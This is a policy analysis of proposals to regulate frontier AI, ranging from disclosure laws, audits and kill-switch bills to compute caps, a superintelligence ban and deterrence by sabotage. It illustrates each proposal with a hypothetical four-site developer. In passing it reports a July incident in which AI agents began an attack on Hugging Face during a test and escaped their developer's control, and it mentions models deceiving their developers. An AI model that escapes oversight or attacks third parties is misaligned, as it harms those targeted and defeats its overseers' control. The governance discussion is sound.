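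The taps and secure computers would become targets for thieves. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* therefore requires that a verification system not make the monitored site less secure. Baker and colleagues want all parties to examine the devices before installation, and they recommend limiting verification to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. If a device could also switch chips off, they suggest requiring several parties to agree before it does so.

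According to Ansari, perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible. A government could also use the records against its critics or to help a favoured company. Countries that import their chips also worry, because a check controlled by the United States gives it power over their data centres.

These drawbacks are easier to accept within one country than between rival countries. Tax inspectors and bank supervisors already see confidential records, and a company can sue an official who leaks them. A national regulator could therefore start with the developers' logs, power bills and inspections, all of which exist today. The United States and China have no court that both would trust with the weights of their best models, so they would need taps and secure computers that have not yet been shown to work against a hostile state.

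## What regulators could require, from audits to a ban

Governments already require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report some incidents. Proposals for stronger rules range from outside audits to a permanent ban on superintelligence, but as of 4 December 2026 most existed only as bills, drafts or voluntary promises. To show how much each proposal would require of an operator, this section uses the four-site company from the earlier example, which trains one model on 120,000 H100s for 90 days.

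### Disclosure and incident reports

The European Union has the strictest law in force. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The four-site company could work this out from its plans, so it would have to give notice early in the run at the latest. It would also have to test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine the model, order the company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

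These powers mostly apply to models that a company puts on the European market. If the four-site company ran its 210,000 copies only for its own research and sold nothing based on them in Europe, it could argue that the Act did not apply.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from in-house use of their models, which would include the 210,000 copies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

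These state laws define an incident narrowly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that they cover actual harm, such as a death, an injury or a loss of property, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Nobody was hurt in the July attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under either law. Lawmakers could fix this by widening the definition. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

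A more basic weakness of disclosure is that the company both writes the plan and reports on its own compliance. But a regulator can hold the company to a published plan, and a false statement about the plan is easier to punish than a vague failure to be careful. This may be why governments that disagree about much else have chosen disclosure first. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

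### Outside auditors

An auditor can check whether a company follows its safety plan. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that California will soon begin to designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks.

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that the accord relies largely on voluntary steps, such as internal and external safety audits, and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI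 Force (short for "Super Intelligence") has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses this deadline breaks no law.

Hiring an auditor also does little to determine what the auditor may see. At the four-site company, an auditor with the job logs of only one site would see a quarter of the training run. An auditor who saw only the finished model would learn nothing about how the company used 210,000 copies of it in-house.

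An auditor who depends on fees from five or six clients has a strong reason not to lose one. Auditors of company accounts face the same problem, and finance has dealt with it by putting private supervisors under public ones. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a similar arrangement for AI, with an industry body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American securities brokers. Altman and Musk praised the idea, while Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national regulator was a mistake.

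Ramzanali and Lenhart reply to Hassabis that FINRA works only because Congress passed the laws it enforces and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves what it does. AI has no such laws or agency. Auditors could still be useful before Congress acts, because they would build skills that a later law could draw on, but until then a developer can ignore their findings.

### Power to stop a model

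The Trump administration has already restricted AI models without a law written for the purpose. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. Companies can't easily appeal informal demands, and officials can drop them without the public easily finding out why. A June executive order also set up voluntary government vetting of advanced models, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*.

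Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would replace such improvisation with a narrow legal power. Outside evaluators would report imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other federal agency could suspend a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the judge could order a halt only if there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

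The draft got a hostile reception. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that it might make stopping a dangerous release harder than it is today. The June case supports this argument, because the Commerce Department acted without a judge. Requiring a court's involvement makes it harder for officials to use threats to extract favours from a company, but a system of fast copies could do a great deal while lawyers prepared the case. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

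The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe in much the same way but leaves the decision to the Commerce Secretary. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend its development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal would require a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court.

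An order under FRONTIER would cover development and internal use, so it could halt both the four-site company's training run and its copies. Because the order would apply to the developer, one would be enough for all four sites as long as the developer obeyed. The fine for disobeying would be up to $10 million per violation per day. A company that could earn an extra $1 billion by finishing a month early might be willing to pay up to $300 million for a single violation lasting 30 days. Its executives might be less willing to disobey, since a wilful violation would be a crime.

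A company also has to be able to carry out the order. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to remain able to stop or shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Software such as Decoupled DiLoCo keeps running when a site closes, so an operator of linked sites would need a command that reached every site, every copy and any computers it rented.

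As written, however, the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. The testing exemption has a sensible aim, since companies should be free to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory, but it should end when an agent escapes.

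### Approval before release

An emergency power can be used only after someone has noticed the emergency. Two bills would add earlier checks. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system under which companies could not release an advanced model without government approval. Targeted News Service carried the bill's announcement on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

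For linked data centres, checks before internal use matter more than checks before release, because a company could do most of the things in Amodei's scenario without releasing anything, by setting its copies to work on its own research. SAFE's evaluators would arrive before the four-site company started its 210,000 copies, whereas a check at release would come too late. SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so Hugging Face would have had a clear claim against OpenAI.

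| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER, July version | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | Registered outside evaluators | Licensed private organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Who can stop it | A federal judge | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| Effect on state laws | Overrides some | Bars new duties on the same subjects | Leaves stronger ones in place | Leaves stronger ones in place |
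| Status on 4 December 2026 | Private draft, under revision | Introduced; Trahan is revising it | Introduced | Discussion draft |

Both bills rely on the Commerce Department, whose testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to operate the gate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued, about an earlier proposal, that such a requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. If the evaluators can't keep up, they either delay harmless models or approve dangerous ones. The institute also suggested that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. SAFE adopts government testing.

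Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three congressional bills and say its biggest problem is delay. Its emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of its other measures would apply only after 18 months. If the largest site's computing capacity continued to double every seven months, it would grow almost sixfold in that time.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, which is not yet a bill, would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years. The company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The four-site company would have to sell either its data centres or its model. If a separate company owned the data centres, regulators could compare its records with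 the developer's and could send a shutdown order to either company. But the framework doesn't define an AI company, and Congress already struggles to pass AI legislation, so it might not act on charter renewals.

### State laws and the prospects in Congress

Disagreement over whether federal rules should override state ones has held up legislation for months. Matt Schruers, head of a computer industry trade association, argues that companies need one national standard and that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects to a proposed three-year block on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

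Opinion in Congress has moved towards Fiefia. Rep. Sara Jacobs said SAFE would be "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Trahan's revision of FRONTIER would also override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revision would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on to the changes.

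None of these bills has passed either chamber, and any that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January will lapse. Democrats will then have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House but not to override a veto by Trump, which takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber. If everyone voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override one.

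### Slowing development down

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked for American support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories were therefore asking for tools to slow development, and left open when anyone should use them.

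Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further in September, calling for evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed with him. Trump disagreed and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

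The second part of the essay, from 30 November, contains a more specific way to slow development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes it as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. If training runs take three months, the wait would cut the rounds of improvement in a year from four to two. It would matter even more if training became very fast, because each round would still take at least 60 days, which would rule out runaway growth.

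But the previous model and the chips would keep working during the wait. A company could spend the 60 days using copies of the previous model to improve its data and algorithms, then start the next run from a better position. Someone would also have to check that no copies of the new model were helping, which at Anthropic would mean checking which model each of some 30,000 agents ran on. An embedded evaluator with access to the job logs could probably do this, and it is much easier than judging what the agents are doing.

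Of the three congressional bills, only SAFE would put a limit on the pace of AI development into law. It would let CAISI require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

If CAISI capped growth in ability at 10 points a year on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a developer whose algorithms didn't improve could use 4.6 times as much training compute each year, since a tenfold increase in compute goes with about 15 points. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, the developer could increase its compute only about 1.5-fold. A limit on inputs would be simpler to check, since CAISI could add up the chips at all four sites, but it wouldn't restrict improvements in algorithms.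 A limit on ability would cover both, but the developer would find out whether it had complied only after training the model.

Congress may start with a milder measure, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems develop their successors on their own. The act would not slow development, but regulators would need its measurements before they could set a limit on the pace.

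### Caps on compute

In November, voters approved more than 40 measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such local restrictions and moratoria mostly concern power, water and cost. A cap aimed at superintelligence would have to limit what the computers do.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed two such caps in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). They would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP or running an AI system at more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The four-site run, at 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would be legal. Epoch AI's design for a ten-gigawatt run would use 50 times as much compute as the training cap allows. No government has adopted the proposal.

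The second cap is unusual because it still applies after training ends. How much it would restrict a population of copies depends on what regulators count. A copy of the model in the earlier example performs about 10¹³ operations per second. If regulators counted the operations performed, ten million copies would fit under the cap, more than enough for Amodei's country of geniuses. If they counted the theoretical capacity of the chips, the four sites would exceed the cap by 20 percent and the company would have to remove 20,000 of its H100s from the system. Capacity is also easier to check than operations performed.

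Better algorithms would gradually undermine both caps, as they do any fixed threshold. Regulators could lower the caps every year, but they would then have to either make companies give up models that were legal when they trained them or exempt older models that were just as capable.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, has proposed far lower limits in response. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require owners to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they would otherwise make even these limits obsolete.

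The four-site company would reach MIRI's limit in about six hours. The largest cluster allowed without registration, 16 H100s, would need five years at 40 percent of its theoretical rate, which is too slow to be practical. Someone could combine many such clusters with low-communication training, but five would still need a year. The participants in Covenant-72B would have had to register, because eight B200s are equivalent to more than 16 H100s.

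| Proposal | Limit on a training run | When the four-site run would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | After about 6 hours |
| Sanders's bill (temporary pause) | 10²⁵ FLOP | On the third day |
| Aguirre's cap | 10²⁷ FLOP | After about 8 months, so not within its 90 days |

Limits as low as MIRI's would burden many small owners of computers and stop companies from training models that they already train without catastrophe. Governments would also have to police what researchers publish. MIRI argues that these burdens are justified because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence needs, so a limit near the present frontier might be too high, and nobody would find out until it was too late to lower it. Whether the limits are worth the burdens depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. The treaty is a proposal by a research institute,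 and no state has signed it.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), which would permanently prohibit superintelligence and temporarily halt the development of models above 10²⁵ operations. A new cabinet-level department would license the development of advanced models and inspect them before release, and it could order dangerous ones disconnected from the internet or disabled. Decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could forfeit assets, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill has been in committee since September.

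Sanders and Casar's summary defines artificial superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the American government. The first part is much easier to meet than Bostrom's definition, since a system that equalled a competent person at everything would qualify. The second part depends on what a system could do to people, so it might apply to a less general system that was exceptionally good at cyberattacks.

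Neither half settles how to count copies. The four-site company could argue that none of its 210,000 copies met the definition alone, while a prosecutor could argue that they met it together. Since prison sentences depend on the answer, a court would probably want a clearer law. The pause is easier to apply, because the company would know before the run that it would pass 10²⁵ operations.

Amodei opposes a halt because people would lose the benefits of AI and because he worries about authoritarian states. Casar answers that slowing down is not enough for systems that humans can't control. His bill calls for international agreements to extend the ban to other countries, but the American ban would bind American companies from the first day, and the agreements might never come. A treaty that took effect only when China signed would avoid restricting American companies alone, but it would let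 development continue until then.

Public support for at least slowing AI development is considerable. In an AP-NORC poll from September, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. A new group called Irreplaceable has started a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, for a halt to all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. That argument supports a temporary pause and doesn't require agreement on a permanent ban.

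### The United States and China

The two countries with the most advanced models have begun to talk about AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called an AI dialogue in its statement.

Trump announced the "joint guardrails" in November without specifying them. An agreement that affected the four-site company would have to state which training runs or clusters it covered, what their owners could not do, who would check compliance, and what would happen if one side cheated. It would also have to define what counts as an incident. If each government decided for itself when to use the channel, either could keep quiet about an embarrassing incident, as companies have done.

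Even so, a channel between governments could be useful without any agreed limits. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might take it for a military attack. A call within the hour could prevent a dangerous response, provided the company had noticed the break-in and told its own government. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 without waiting for an agreement on weapons. They signed the treaty that banned most nuclear tests less than two months later, though the hotline didn't produce it.

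### One project for several countries

Governments could allow only one developer instead of supervising many. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an organisation, run by several countries, that would be the only one in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The proposal has no legal standing. If it were adopted, the four-site company would have to stop its run and might end up renting its chips to the consortium.

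A single project would end the race that pushes companies to cut corners, but it would also concentrate enormous power in whoever controlled it. Member countries would have to trust each other not to copy the model's weights and leave. Linked data centres could reduce this problem if each country hosted one stage of a pipeline. Each site would then hold only some of the model's layers, so no country could run the model without the others. Any member government could also halt the work by closing its site.

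The arrangement would be slower than a single campus, and spies could still try to collect the missing layers. The founding members would also have to agree on who gets a site and who gets a vote. Forethought has cited Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964, as a precedent. The United States initially held a majority share but gave up part of it as other countries joined. China is unlikely to accept such terms, and the United States is unlikely to join on equal terms while it believes it is ahead.

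### Deterrence by sabotage

If states can't agree on limits, they might still restrain each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival close to dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project. It could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and, at the extreme, bomb the data centres. Because each side would expect this, neither would rush to build superintelligence.

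Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that this threat already exists and that governments should make it more stable, for example by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities. Operators would have no new legal duties, but their sites would become military targets.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, relying on intelligence about a project the rival is trying to hide. A government may be too late if it waits for certainty, or may start a war if it acts on a false alarm. David Abecassis of MIRI adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the thresholds would have to be earlier and easier to observe than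 the start of an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfectly clear red lines and that the alternatives are worse.

Linking data centres makes the threat of sabotage less credible. A tightly coupled run depends on every site and on long stretches of fibre, so a saboteur could stall it by cutting cables. A run with Decoupled DiLoCo would continue after losing a site, and every surviving site would still have a copy of the weights. An attacker would have to hit most of the sites at nearly the same time to stop the project, which would look much more like the start of a war than covert sabotage.
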